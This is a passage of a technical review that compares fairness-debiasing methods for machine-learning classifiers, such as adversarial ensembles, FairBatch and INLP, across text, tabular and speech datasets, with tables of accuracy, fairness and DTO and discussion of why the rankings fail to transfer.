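A model that improves on another in both measures always has a lower DTO. But Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) point out in *Fair Enough* that DTO assumes users don't prefer one measure to the other. It also implies a trade-off between accuracy and fairness that nobody chose. For the ensemble above, one more point of accuracy lowers DTO as much as 2.5 more points of fairness. On the four-group version of Bios, where accuracy is near 80 and fairness near 60, one more point of fairness lowers DTO as much as almost two more points of accuracy.

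How DTO weighs accuracy against fairness also depends on where the ideal point is. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues set it at the best accuracy and the smallest gap that any tested method reached. On Moji, the adversarial methods were within 1% of that ideal accuracy, so almost all of their distance came from fairness. *fairlib* sets the ideal point at 100 for both measures, so most of the distance comes from accuracy. The older paper's scores are also on a different scale, where the orthogonal ensemble has a DTO of 0.123.

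### Eight methods in one framework

The *fairlib* researchers tuned eight debiasing methods using the same software and data splits, and used DTO to choose among the trained models. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs, except for INLP, which they ran once. Bios here has two groups, men and women.

| Method | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness | Moji DTO | Bios accuracy | Bios fairness | Bios DTO |
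|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.30 ± 0.46 | 61.19 ± 0.44 | 47.68 | 82.25 ± 0.24 | 85.11 ± 0.81 | 23.17 |
| Balanced training | 75.39 ± 0.14 | 87.75 ± 0.38 | 27.49 | 83.83 ± 0.25 | 90.54 ± 0.91 | 18.73 |
| One adversary | 75.64 ± 0.73 | 89.33 ± 0.56 | 26.59 | 81.66 ± 0.22 | 90.74 ± 0.77 | 20.54 |
| Orthogonal ensemble | 75.55 ± 0.41 | 90.40 ± 0.12 | 26.27 | 81.85 ± 0.19 | 90.64 ± 0.48 | 20.42 |
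| Class-aware orthogonal ensemble | 75.02 ± 0.69 | 90.87 ± 0.17 | 26.60 | 81.91 ± 0.34 | 88.96 ± 0.59 | 21.19 |
| FairBatch | 75.06 ± 0.60 | 90.55 ± 0.50 | 26.67 | 82.24 ± 0.13 | 89.50 ± 1.25 | 20.63 |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 75.73 ± 0.34 | 87.82 ± 0.43 | 27.15 | 82.06 ± 0.16 | 84.27 ± 0.83 | 23.86 |
| Loss-difference method | 75.28 ± 0.50 | 89.23 ± 0.79 | 26.97 | 81.78 ± 0.27 | 88.87 ± 0.94 | 21.35 |
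| INLP | 73.34 | 85.60 | 30.30 | 82.30 | 88.62 | 21.04 |

On Moji, the orthogonal ensemble's DTO is 0.32 better than one adversary's and 0.40 better than FairBatch's. If accuracy and fairness vary independently from run to run, the standard error of each difference is between 0.3 and 0.4, so five more runs could easily change the order. On Bios, the three methods' DTOs are within 0.21 of one another, which is also no more than the variation between runs.

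The methods differ a little more clearly on fairness alone. On Moji, the orthogonal ensemble is 1.07 points fairer than a single adversary at almost the same accuracy, a difference of about four standard errors. But that standard error covers only the variation between training runs. The test set has 8,000 tweets, 2,000 for each combination of sentiment and dialect, and a different sample of that size would shift each fairness score by about 1 point. Part of that error cancels when both methods are tested on the same tweets, so the advantage on Moji may be real, but it disappears on Bios.

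Moving the ideal point to the best values in the table changes the ranking on Moji. The orthogonal ensemble stays first, but the single adversary falls from second to fourth, behind FairBatch and the class-aware ensemble, because its lower fairness now outweighs its higher accuracy.

Only balanced training on Bios stands out. Its DTO is 1.7 points better than the orthogonal ensemble's, a gap of more than six standard errors. The lead comes entirely from accuracy, since its fairness score is about the same as the adversarial methods'. It is also 1.6 points more accurate than the standard model, which is surprising because it trains on a different mix of men and women from the one in the test set.

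In *Balancing out Bias*, balanced training had a similar fairness score on Bios (90.3) but only 79.4% accuracy. The standard model's accuracy was about the same in both papers, so a generally better network can't explain the 4.4-point rise in *fairlib*. The *fairlib* researchers attribute it to better tuning and model selection. The method's first place on Bios depends on those 4.4 points, so another group should repeat the experiment.

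The trade-off curves lead to somewhat different conclusions from the DTO column. The loss-difference method ranks seventh of nine on Bios by DTO, but the *fairlib* researchers judged from the curves that it could be the best choice there, because it reached much better fairness than the others at comparable accuracy. On Moji, the curves of every method except INLP nearly coincide up to a fairness score of about 90, and beyond that the class-aware orthogonal ensemble does best. The models selected by DTO on Moji come from the part of the curves where the methods differ least.

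### How much of the 2021 gain survives better tuning

The original 2021 experiment on the orthogonal ensemble suggests a larger benefit from several adversaries. Han and colleagues reported no combined fairness score, but subtracting the root mean square of their two average gaps from 100 gives approximate scores to set beside those in *fairlib*:

| Method | Fairness, calculated from 2021 gaps | Fairness, *fairlib* | DTO, calculated from 2021 results | DTO, *fairlib* |
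|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adversary | 77.8 | 89.33 | 34.0 | 26.59 |
| Plain ensemble | 76.0 | Not tested | 35.3 | Not tested |
| Orthogonal ensemble | 81.5 | 90.40 | 31.5 | 26.27 |

The orthogonal ensemble's advantage over one adversary falls from about 3.7 points to 1.1 in fairness, and from 2.5 to 0.3 in DTO. The calculation is approximate because it combines averages instead of individual runs. The error must be small, though, since the combined gaps in *Balancing out Bias*, 22.2 for one adversary and 18.5 for the orthogonal ensemble, match these scores.

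Debiasing with a single adversary scored 11.5 points higher on fairness in the later paper than in the 2021 paper. That increase is three times what the extra adversaries and the orthogonality penalty added in 2021. With the later training and tuning, the single-adversary method was almost 8 points fairer than the original orthogonal ensemble.

The experiments differed in more than tuning. In 2021, Han and colleagues used the same λ for all the adversarial models and saved the version of each that performed best on the development data. The *fairlib* researchers ran each model five times instead of ten, tuned the methods more systematically, and used DTO to choose both the settings and when to stop training. The learning rate may have changed too. Han and colleagues used a rate 100 times higher in their 2022 experiments than in 2021, and the standard model in the 2022 experiments has the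 same average results as the one in *fairlib*. These changes could account for much of the improvement in both methods, but they don't explain why the single-adversary method improved more, unless the 2021 settings had suited it less well.

The *fairlib* comparison omits the plain ensemble, so these results don't show whether the remaining 1.1 points come from the orthogonality penalty or just from having more adversaries. On Bios, *Balancing out Bias* reports nearly the same gap with one adversary (12.7 points) as with the orthogonal ensemble (12.6).

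INLP's results changed more between the earlier and later experiments than those of any adversarial method. On Bios it went from 70.5% accuracy and a fairness score of 93.3 to 82.3% and 88.6, most likely because the later experiments used fewer projections. INLP seems to lower accuracy by 12 points in the earlier results, but it doesn't lower it at all in the later ones. Its DTO on Moji fell by 15.9 points, which is several times the range of DTO among the other debiasing methods in *fairlib*.

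*Balancing out Bias* lists the standard model's gap on Moji as 31.0 points, which is probably a mistake. The 2021 averages imply a gap of 41.0, and *fairlib* reports 38.8. If 31.0 is wrong, balanced training closed nearly half of the gap rather than a third.

Thorough tuning also takes much longer for some methods than for others. In *Balancing out Bias*, the standard model trained on Moji in 35 seconds, and balanced training took slightly less. Training with one adversary took about 21 minutes, 36 times as long as the standard model, and the orthogonal ensemble took about 64 minutes, 109 times as long. For their 2022 paper, Han and colleagues trained models on Moji with 108 combinations of settings, five times each, using about 300 hours of GPU time. With a fixed amount of GPU time, someone could try many more settings of a reweighting method than of an ensemble.

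### The fairest model within an accuracy allowance

The 2022 comparison by Han and colleagues selected the fairest models that lost at most 5% of accuracy on the development data, instead of those with the lowest DTO. The table shows the selected models. Bios here has four groups, each combining a gender with an economic status.

| Method | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness | Moji DTO | Bios accuracy | Bios fairness | Bios DTO |
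|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.30 ± 0.46 | 61.19 ± 1.44 | 47.68 | 81.52 ± 0.24 | 55.54 ± 2.95 | 48.15 |
| One adversary | 68.06 ± 10.13 | 92.92 ± 4.08 | 32.71 | 77.22 ± 2.97 | 61.99 ± 2.22 | 44.31 |
| Orthogonal ensemble | 71.86 ± 0.48 | 94.72 ± 1.35 | 28.63 | 78.10 ± 1.38 | 62.60 ± 1.88 | 43.34 |
| Class-aware orthogonal ensemble | 72.36 ± 1.00 | 95.91 ± 1.56 | 27.94 | 77.47 ± 1.68 | 63.73 ± 3.45 | 42.70 |
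| FairBatch | 74.18 ± 0.62 | 90.47 ± 1.40 | 27.52 | 80.57 ± 0.63 | 61.80 ± 2.04 | 42.86 |
| INLP | 70.92 | 85.36 | 32.56 | 80.41 | 59.39 | 45.09 |

FairBatch has the best DTO on Moji, but its lead of 0.42 over the class-aware orthogonal ensemble is smaller than the standard error of the difference. The ensemble is 5.4 points fairer but 1.8 points less accurate, so a user with a firm requirement for either fairness or accuracy could easily choose between them.

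Raising the allowance to 10% did not change FairBatch's results on either dataset. None of the settings Han and colleagues tried made it fairer by giving up more accuracy, and they attributed this limit to its resampling. With an adversary, raising λ can keep pushing the model towards fairness, until it eventually stops learning the main task.

This seems to have happened to the single adversary, whose accuracy on Moji varied by ±10 points. As with the separate adversaries for each class, one failed run in five would explain the variation if the other four had an accuracy of about 72.6%. The fairness figures are also consistent with one failure. A failed run scores 100, and four others at about 91.2 would reproduce the average of 92.92 and nearly all of the spread.

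Without the failed run, the DTO with one adversary would be about 28.8 instead of 32.7, nearly the same as the orthogonal ensemble's 28.6, so most of the ensemble's apparent lead in DTO may come from a single run. The ensemble's runs can fail too. At the 10% allowance, its accuracy was 64.1% ± 12.9, which is what three good runs and two failed ones would give.

Anyone who checks the accuracy of a finished model will notice such a failure and can train again, so failures add training time more than they lower the quality of the final model. Averages that include failed runs make the method look less accurate than its usable models are.

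The orthogonal ensemble's results on Moji also differ between the two papers. *fairlib* reports 75.55% accuracy and 90.40 fairness, compared with 71.86% and 94.72 here. This is partly because DTO favours accuracy on this dataset, while selection under the allowance gives up as much accuracy as is permitted.

### Two datasets called Bios

On Bios, FairBatch improves on the standard model's fairness score by 4.4 points in *fairlib* and by 6.3 points, from 55.54 to 61.80, in the 2022 comparison. The standard model scores much higher in *fairlib*, at 85.11, although its accuracy is almost the same in both papers. The papers use different groups, so FairBatch's 61.80 can't be compared directly with that 85.11.

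About half of the drop from 85 to 56 comes from the formula, which adds up the deviations of all groups. With two groups, the gap was 14.9 points, or 7.4 per group. Four groups with the same average deviation would have a gap of 29.8 points. The actual gap was 44.5 points, or 11.1 per group, so the average deviation was also larger.

Some of that increase must be noise, because combining two attributes leaves very few people in some groups. Only about two rappers in the training set are women from outside the wealthy economies, and with the same proportions the test set would have about one. Her group's true positive rate would then be either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the model classifies her correctly. Suppose the model recognises 70% of rappers overall. Her group's rate would differ from the overall rate by either 70 or 30 points. If the deviations of the other three groups total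 30 points, the gap for rappers is either 100 or 60, which changes the combined fairness score for all 28 occupations by about 2.5 points. That is more than the 1.9-point range of fairness scores among the adversarial methods and FairBatch in the table.

*Fair Enough*, which also used four groups, reports unstable fairness scores. One INLP model scored 54.4 on the development data and 62.4 on the test data. Another had 29.8% accuracy and a fairness score of 100 on the test data, which is what a model would get by labelling everyone a professor. Such a model treats all groups alike and should score 100 on any data, but it scored 86.6 on the development data, probably because at least one combination of occupation and group had nobody in it. Researchers choose their models on the development data, so such errors affect which model they report.

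Han and colleagues trained the main model on all the biographies but the adversaries only on the 28% with both labels. This preserves accuracy, but the larger training set does not solve the problem, because the adversaries still learn about the rarest groups from very few people.

### How the selection rule changes the winner

In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues took models that already existed for the four-group Bios data and changed only the rule for choosing among them. They applied each rule to the development data and measured DTO on the test data:

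| Rule for choosing the model | INLP | One adversary | Orthogonal ensemble | Class-aware adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy with fairness up at least 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
| Highest accuracy with fairness up at least 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** |
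| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness within a 5-point loss of accuracy | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
| Highest fairness within a 10-point loss of accuracy | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Every method ranks first under at least one rule. Earlier papers had used most of these rules, so they could have reported different winners from the same trained models.

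Some of the wins are weak evidence that one method is better than another. INLP can win the highest-accuracy row with a fairness score of only 62.4 because choosing the highest accuracy selects models with almost no debiasing. Choosing the highest fairness selects very inaccurate models, such as a class-aware adversary with 37.9% accuracy. The single adversary wins the last row by 0.7 points, but accuracy and fairness varied by several points between runs for two of its competitors.

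The larger differences within a column are harder to dismiss. On the same dataset, the single adversary had 81.5% accuracy and a fairness score of 59.5 under the highest-accuracy rule, but 64.6% and 83.7 under the lowest-DTO rule. These two results are further apart than those of any two debiasing methods in the 2022 comparison on Bios.

Han and colleagues propose avoiding selection by measuring the area under the whole trade-off curve, where higher is better. The orthogonal ensemble scored 44.5, the class-aware adversary 44.0, one adversary 43.6 and INLP 39.8. They conclude that the orthogonal ensemble is slightly better overall than the class-aware adversary, but they give no margin of error for the half-point lead. A method can also raise its total area by doing well in parts of the curve that nobody would use. To fix this, they count only the part above a minimum accuracy or fairness,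 which again requires someone to choose a threshold.

Choosing when to stop training is another form of selection. Han and colleagues compared the same standard model after five and nine passes through the data. For paralegals, the earlier version treated the four groups more equally but recognised fewer paralegals in every group. Whether it is fairer depends on whether one cares about the differences between groups or about how well the model performs for each group.

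They recommend that researchers report how many examples each combination of class and group contains, and explain how they combine the gaps. They also suggest publishing a table for each group that counts how often the model assigned each occupation to people in each true occupation. For 28 occupations and four groups, the tables would contain 3,136 numbers, which readers could use to calculate almost any fairness measure.

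### What an artificial skew can show

Sentiment and dialect are related in Moji's skewed training data but not in its test set. Researchers therefore know the cause of the bias and can check whether a method stops the model from relying on that relation. Natural data rarely allows such a clear test.

Using a balanced test set can also make debiasing look less harmful to accuracy than it might be in practice. In the 2021 experiment, the orthogonal ensemble was 74.5% accurate on the balanced test set, compared with 71.6% for the standard model. If the test tweets had the same 80/20 skew as the training tweets, the standard model would be about 83.6% accurate and the ensemble about 79.5%, based on the reported gaps, so the ensemble's 3-point gain would become a 4-point loss. On Bios, where the training and test data have the same natural imbalance, every method in *fairlib* except balanced training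 and INLP lost a little accuracy, and INLP's accuracy barely rose.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) varied the training data to see how much the rankings depend on it. For Bios, they gradually changed the gender mix from the original to a balanced one, and then to the reverse of the original. The share of women among nurses, for example, went from 90% to 50% to 10%. For Moji, they varied both the skew and the share of happy tweets. They kept the test data the same throughout.

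When happy and sad tweets were equally common, every method except INLP gave steady results as the AAE share of the happy class went from 20% to 80%. *Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning* (2021) reports instead that the adversarial method introduced that year kept its predictive performance but became less fair as the skew increased. Model selection may explain the disagreement. Han, Shen and colleagues chose models by DTO at each level of skew, so the strength of debiasing could rise with the bias.

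When 90% of the training tweets were happy, the rankings changed. Two methods that correct for rare classes as well as rare groups had the best accuracy and DTO. One weighted every combination of class and group equally, and the other was the loss-difference method in the version that compares each group's loss with the overall average. The adversaries did worse because an adversary trained on few examples of a group learns little about it. But on Bios, when only the gender balance varied, the adversarial methods were among the fairest. They don't divide the data by occupation, so the 28 classes did not hurt them.

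FairBatch needs enough examples of every combination of label and group. On the versions of Bios furthest from the original, it stopped with an error because a batch contained nobody from one of the groups. On Moji, Shen and colleagues found that FairBatch could not learn a decent model from 1,000 training tweets or fewer, while their loss-difference method still worked. With the usual skew, 1,000 tweets include about 100 from each of the two smaller combinations.

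Han and colleagues concluded that no method is best under all conditions, and that results on the standard datasets alone cannot support general claims about which methods work.

Some of the unfairness on Moji does not come from the skew. In their unskewed runs, where dialect and sentiment were unrelated in training, fairness scores were still only about 82 to 90. The best debiased models in *fairlib*, trained on heavily skewed data, scored about 90. Debiasing had removed most of the bias that researchers had put into the data, but the models still recognised sentiment less evenly across the two dialects than equal opportunity requires. The standard model was fairer when AAE tweets made up 40% of the happy class than when they made up half.

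## Whether the rankings hold on other datasets

Moji and Bios are both collections of English text, so a ranking based on them could easily fail on census records or speech. The seven broader comparisons covered here were all published since 2024. Only one includes an ensemble of adversaries and none includes FairBatch, so they contain little evidence on whether several adversaries beat FairBatch. Most of their evidence is about how stable the rankings of debiasing methods are in general, and how a single adversary compares with other methods.

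### Seven comparisons from 2024 to 2026

The broadest comparison uses FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets with software that prepares them in a standard way. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) combined the datasets with their protected attributes to make 136 scenarios, such as a bank's customer records with age as the protected attribute. The datasets have between 118 and 3.2 million records, and nearly 60% come from the United States.

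Two earlier studies changed the conditions of the comparison instead. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used the methods and tabular datasets of an existing benchmark and varied the training settings. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) varied the definition of the groups, the fairness measure and the type of output.

The other four papers are narrower. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, tested a new penalty on the distance between two groups' distributions of predictions. Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, compared adversarial debiasing with a correction added to an already trained model. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, trained classifiers on synthetic data designed to protect the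 privacy of the people in the original records. *EMO-Debias* covers emotion recognition in speech.

| Comparison | Datasets | Debiasing methods | Repeats | Settings tried | Adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simson and colleagues | 44, in 136 scenarios | 7 | 5 seeds | One model per method, scenario and seed | One |
| Ganesh and colleagues | 7 | 7 | Several seeds | Batch size, learning rate, architecture and debiasing strength | One, in two methods |
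| Defrance and colleagues | 6 | 10 | 5 seeds | A range of debiasing strengths | One |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 10 splits | Grid search for every method | None in the main comparison |
| *EMO-Debias* | 2, each with two speech encoders | 13 | No spread reported | One fixed adversarial weight | One, and an orthogonal ensemble of three |
| Eberhard and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 50 seeds, 5 folds each | Search over model settings and adversarial weight | One |
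| Angelozzi and Arcolezi | 4 | 8 | 20 seeds | Defaults, plus 25 settings for each of two methods | None |

Results for one adversary don't necessarily apply to several. In Stacey and colleagues' experiments, extra adversaries helped with large representations but made almost no difference with the smallest. FairGround's adversarial method is the one Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell proposed in 2018, in which the adversary receives only the model's output. Its results are therefore a poor guide to ensembles whose adversaries receive a hidden layer.

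### How much the order changes

Simson and colleagues trained 5,440 models, one for each combination of scenario, seed and method, including a standard logistic regression. Each method therefore appears at only one point on its trade-off curve. Many of the methods changed accuracy or fairness by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The rankings varied considerably between datasets and seeds, and no method consistently ranked first. Adversarial debiasing was one of three methods that tended to rank well, but its gains in fairness often came with a sharp drop in predictive performance. Another of the three, Learning Fair Representations, sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

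FairGround also provides a more direct measure of how far results carry over. For each scenario, Simson and colleagues recorded how much every method changed accuracy and fairness compared with logistic regression. They then calculated the rank correlation between scenarios, which is 1 if the changes come in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. Starting from one scenario, they repeatedly added the one whose results correlated least with those already chosen. They reached 22 scenarios before the average correlation of the next one rose to zero. This shows that a researcher could choose a sizable number of datasets and get a ranking that another choice would contradict. It doesn't show how much rankings differ between two typical datasets, because the search selected for low correlations and would have found some in random noise too.

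Training settings can change the ranking even on a single dataset. The Fair Fairness Benchmark of 2023 used one group of settings for all methods and found that a penalty called HSIC gave the best trade-off. HSIC measures how strongly predictions depend on the protected attribute by comparing pairs of examples within a batch. Ganesh and colleagues started from this benchmark and, on the Adult census data, found settings where two other penalties did as well or better. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well elsewhere failed to converge, while the two adversarial methods, AdvDebias and LAFTR, which had not stood out before, gave good fairness scores.

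HSIC also lost its lead on COMPAS and on a set of 1,000 German credit records. Both datasets are small and were used with small training batches, which give HSIC fewer pairs to compare. Most datasets in the earlier benchmark were large, so averaging across them hid this weakness. FairBatch and supervised contrastive learning also depend on what each batch contains, so batch size could affect their rankings too.

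LAFTR, whose adversary takes a hidden representation as input, did poorly on most datasets but well on COMPAS. Ganesh and colleagues suggest this is because COMPAS had the fewest input features in their experiments, which makes a good representation easier to learn. But the version of COMPAS that Liu and colleagues prepared has 405 features, compared with 101 for Adult. If the explanation is right, LAFTR could lose its advantage on COMPAS when the same records are prepared with more features.

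Ganesh and colleagues then kept only the best models that each method had produced under any setting. Several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were on the German data. Part of this may be luck, since keeping the best of many runs favours methods whose results vary a lot, especially on a dataset as small as the German one, which covers 1,000 people. But the similarity between methods fits the *fairlib* results on Moji, where most differences between methods were no larger than the variation between runs.

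Angelozzi and Arcolezi found that tuning made little difference, but they tuned only two methods, neither of which has an adversary. For one of them, they varied the number of training steps and the stopping rule but kept the permitted amount of unfairness fixed. They therefore didn't test how sensitive an adversary is to λ, which controls that amount.

The best methods in Angelozzi and Arcolezi's study adjust a finished model's decisions. One reverses uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group, and the other changes decisions at random, with probabilities chosen to give each group the same error rates. Angelozzi and Arcolezi scored each result by a distance similar to DTO. In 72.8% of comparisons, the better of these two methods beat the best method that changes the training data, and in 79.2% it beat the best that changes the training procedure. The average improvements were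 small, at 2.0 and 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. Both methods also require a person's group when making a decision, while adversarial debiasing and FairBatch do not.

### The form of the labels, groups and outputs

Most comparisons measure accuracy against the same kind of labels that the model trained on. If those labels are biased, a model loses measured accuracy by becoming less biased. Defrance and colleagues avoided this problem with a dataset of 856 students, each labeled with both people's predictions of how the student would do at school and the student's actual results. They trained models on the predictions.

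Fairer models were less accurate, as usual, when accuracy was measured against more of the predictions, but more accurate when it was measured against the actual results. The ranking of the methods also changed, and those with the better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the actual results. If people underestimate students whose parents had little education, for example, a model that copies this mistake will look accurate until someone checks it against the students' actual results. We can't tell from one small dataset how often this happens, but it makes a loss of accuracy on biased labels weak evidence against a debiasing method.

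The amount of unfairness a method has to correct also depends on how the groups are defined before training. Defrance and colleagues used three definitions. Binary groups divide people in two, parallel groups consider several attributes one at a time, and intersectional groups treat every combination of attributes as a group. They measured unfairness as the largest relative difference between a group's average score and the overall average. On a US census task about public health insurance, the same standard model had an unfairness of 5% with binary groups, 17% with parallel groups and 48% with intersectional groups.

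The researchers set limits on the permitted fairness violation and reported the best model within each one. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The standard model had an AUROC of 81.2%. LAFTR reached 80.8% with binary groups but only 74.6% at one of the limits for parallel groups, while a penalty designed for such scores stayed at 81.2%.

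The type of output mattered at least as much. Error Parity sets a separate decision threshold for each group. When Defrance and colleagues judged it on yes-or-no decisions with binary groups, its accuracy was 78.8%, the same as the standard model's, but when they judged it on scores, its AUROC was about 12 points lower than the standard model's. Error Parity is designed to produce fair decisions, so a comparison based on scores tests it on a task it was not designed for.

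### An orthogonal ensemble on emotional speech

The only direct re-test of several adversaries gave a much worse result than the experiments on text. *EMO-Debias* trained models to recognise emotions in two collections of recordings, one from podcasts and one of actors. The training data was deliberately unbalanced so that every emotion had 20 recordings of one gender for each recording of the other. The podcast data had 3,357 recordings of angry men and 167 of angry women. The test data kept its original mix.

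The table shows results with WavLM, one of the two speech encoders. The F1 score combines how many cases of an emotion the model finds with how often its predictions of that emotion are correct. All figures are on a 100-point scale.

| Method | F1, podcasts | TPR gap, podcasts | Demographic parity gap, podcasts | F1, actors | TPR gap, actors | Demographic parity gap, actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
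| Standard | 43 | 19 | 12 | 65 | 28 | 10 |
| One adversary | 39 | 52 | 3 | 64 | 64 | 4 |
| Orthogonal ensemble | 41 | 52 | 4 | 64 | 65 | 5 |
| Reweighting | 37 | 8 | 8 | 65 | 17 | 6 |
| Down-sampling | 35 | 9 | 9 | 60 | 9 | 3 |

Both adversarial methods reduced the demographic parity gap but more than doubled the TPR gap. Using three adversaries instead of one made almost no difference. Reweighting narrowed both gaps on both datasets, although it lowered F1 by 6 points on the podcasts. Results with the other encoder, XLSR, were similar, except that on the podcasts three adversaries reduced the demographic parity gap much less than one did.

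The researchers suggest that hiding gender disrupts the relations between emotions that occur together. A simpler explanation is the 20 to 1 skew in the training data, which lets anyone who knows a speaker's emotion guess their gender correctly 95% of the time. An adversary that isn't given the emotion label therefore pushes the encoder to hide emotion along with gender, which conflicts with the task of predicting emotion. Moji has the same kind of conflict, but the figure there is 80%. A class-aware adversary, which is given the label, would avoid the conflict, but the researchers didn't test one.

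Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. On the actors' recordings, one adversary raised the gap in F1 score between men and women from 12 points to 66, yet lowered the overall F1 score by only 1 point. Both can be true only if the model became much better at recognising some emotions in one gender and much worse in the other. There is no reason to expect adversarial training to cause such an improvement, so the calculation may contain an error.

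The ensemble's settings were not tuned for these data either. The researchers used an adversarial weight of 3.2 throughout, four times the value that Han and colleagues chose on Moji in 2021, when they also averaged the adversaries' losses. The paper describes the speech encoder as frozen, but also as updated during training to confuse the adversaries. If the encoder was frozen, the adversaries could change very little. The result is a warning against using an untuned ensemble on very skewed data, but weak evidence about what a tuned one could do.

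### The case for adversarial methods

These comparisons may often test adversarial debiasing badly. FairGround runs each method once per scenario and seed, but an adversary's results depend strongly on λ. A sharp loss of accuracy may just mean that λ was too high for that dataset.

Eberhard and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They trained decision-tree models against one adversary on three datasets and searched for the weight that gave both groups favourable predictions at about the same rate. This criterion is demographic parity, although they call it equalized odds.

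| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, one adversary | Accuracy, later correction | Ratio of favourable rates, standard | Ratio, one adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 70.6% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Adult | 80.4% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| COMPAS | 66.3% | 65.9% | 65.8% | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The adversary removed nearly all of the disparity and lowered accuracy by between 0.4 and 2.3 points. Accuracy fell most on the Adult dataset, where the standard model had predicted a high income for almost no women. The correction applied after the main training did equally well, but it also trains against an adversary. The similar results therefore show that adversarial debiasing still works at that later stage, but not that it matches methods of a different kind.

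The evidence on whether the rankings hold on other datasets comes mainly from Ganesh and colleagues, who found that the adversarial methods they tested were competitive on some datasets once tuned. On Adult, though, the methods they single out as excellent all use penalties. Defrance and colleagues found that LAFTR reached good trade-offs on equal opportunity even though it was not set up for that goal. They suggest that LAFTR corrects bias at a deeper level than methods that only change the data.

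Adversarial training also added much less training time in these experiments than on text. On KDDCensus, one of the census datasets that Ganesh and colleagues used, AdvDebias took 6 minutes 50 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 45 seconds for the standard model and about 10 minutes for HSIC. On Moji, training with one adversary had taken 36 times as long as the standard model. The added time evidently depends on the implementation and the network, so the Moji figure, like the accuracy rankings, does not generalize.

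Ganesh and colleagues also found a disadvantage of AdvDebias that average scores don't show. They collected models of similar accuracy and counted how many people received different predictions from different models. On Adult, the share was 17% with standard training, 30% with a penalty on the demographic parity gap and 47% with AdvDebias. AdvDebias also had the highest share on the bank and German data. Two equally accurate and equally fair models can therefore treat many individuals differently, and which model an organisation deploys may depend on a random seed. The share tends to rise with the number of models in the collection, so comparing methods this way requires collections of similar size.

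### Why results fail to transfer

Very small groups make rankings unreliable. In one split of the actors' recordings, the 20-to-1 ratio left two sad men in the training data and seven in the test data. Recognising one more of those seven raises the true positive rate (TPR) for sad men by 14 points. Greater imbalance also increases the bias that a method has to correct. With no debiasing, the TPR gap on these recordings rose from 10 points when the genders were balanced to 31 at a ratio of 40 to 1. The researchers compared the debiasing methods mainly at 20 to 1, and their ranking could differ at a milder ratio.

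How far the fairness measures conflict depends on each group's base rate, the share of its members whose correct label is positive. In the version of Adult that Zhao and colleagues used, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. A model that predicts a high income for 20% of each group can identify every high-earning woman but at most 65% of high-earning men. Enforcing demographic parity can therefore create a large TPR gap in the opposite direction, favouring women.

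The results of Liu and colleagues fit this explanation. On Adult, a penalty on the difference in positive rates cut the demographic parity gap between men and women from 16.5 points to 1.3, but raised the TPR gap from 8.4 to 20.2. With race as the protected attribute, the same penalty cut the demographic parity gap from 13.5 to 2.5 and the TPR gap from 9.3 to about 2.2. Three other existing penalties also widened the TPR gap for gender and narrowed it for race, while the new Cauchy-Schwarz penalty narrowed it for both. Even on the same dataset, whether four of the five methods helped or harmed equal opportunity depended on the protected attribute.

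The loss in accuracy changes too. The five penalties lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points on Adult with gender, and by 13 to 16 points on photographs of celebrities labelled as attractive or not. On the photographs, the standard model's rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 52 points, so the penalties had to change far more decisions.

Datasets also differ in how well the other features predict the protected attribute. Simson and colleagues trained models to predict, from a dataset's characteristics, how much each method would change the equalized-odds gap. Averaged over all the methods, the predictability of the protected attribute was the most important characteristic. It is high in Moji and Bios, where attackers recovered race and gender from the standard model's hidden layer about 86% and 99% of the time, respectively. When the other features contain little information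 about the attribute, additional adversaries have less to detect, so an advantage for ensembles on text may disappear on a small tabular dataset.

For adversarial debiasing, however, the predictability of the protected attribute mattered less than the share of columns containing whole numbers or yes-or-no values. This is surprising because the adversary is trained to predict that attribute. The column types may indicate which source or field a dataset comes from. The 136 scenarios come from only 44 datasets, so such patterns are better treated as suggestions for experiments than as rules for choosing a method.

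A different fairness measure can reverse a conclusion even on the same data. Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared models trained on private synthetic data with and without debiasing. On average, debiasing reduced the TPR gap by 11.9 points and the demographic parity gap by 8.8, but increased the difference in accuracy between groups by 2.0. It improved the TPR gap in 72.6% of comparisons, but the accuracy difference in only 40.0%.

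Results also depend on which parts of the model the adversary can change. The ensemble experiments on Moji used a frozen encoder with two trainable layers above it, so they don't show how several adversaries would affect a speech or language model whose weights are all trainable.

Datasets with the same name can contain different data. ACSIncome, a newer census dataset for predicting income, has 1,664,500 records in ABCFair and 195,665 in the version that Liu and colleagues used. Angelozzi and Arcolezi used 16,337 records from Utah and lowered the income threshold from $50,000 to $38,000, which changes the base rates. Adult has 101 features in one of these papers and 10 in another.

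### What a credible comparison must report

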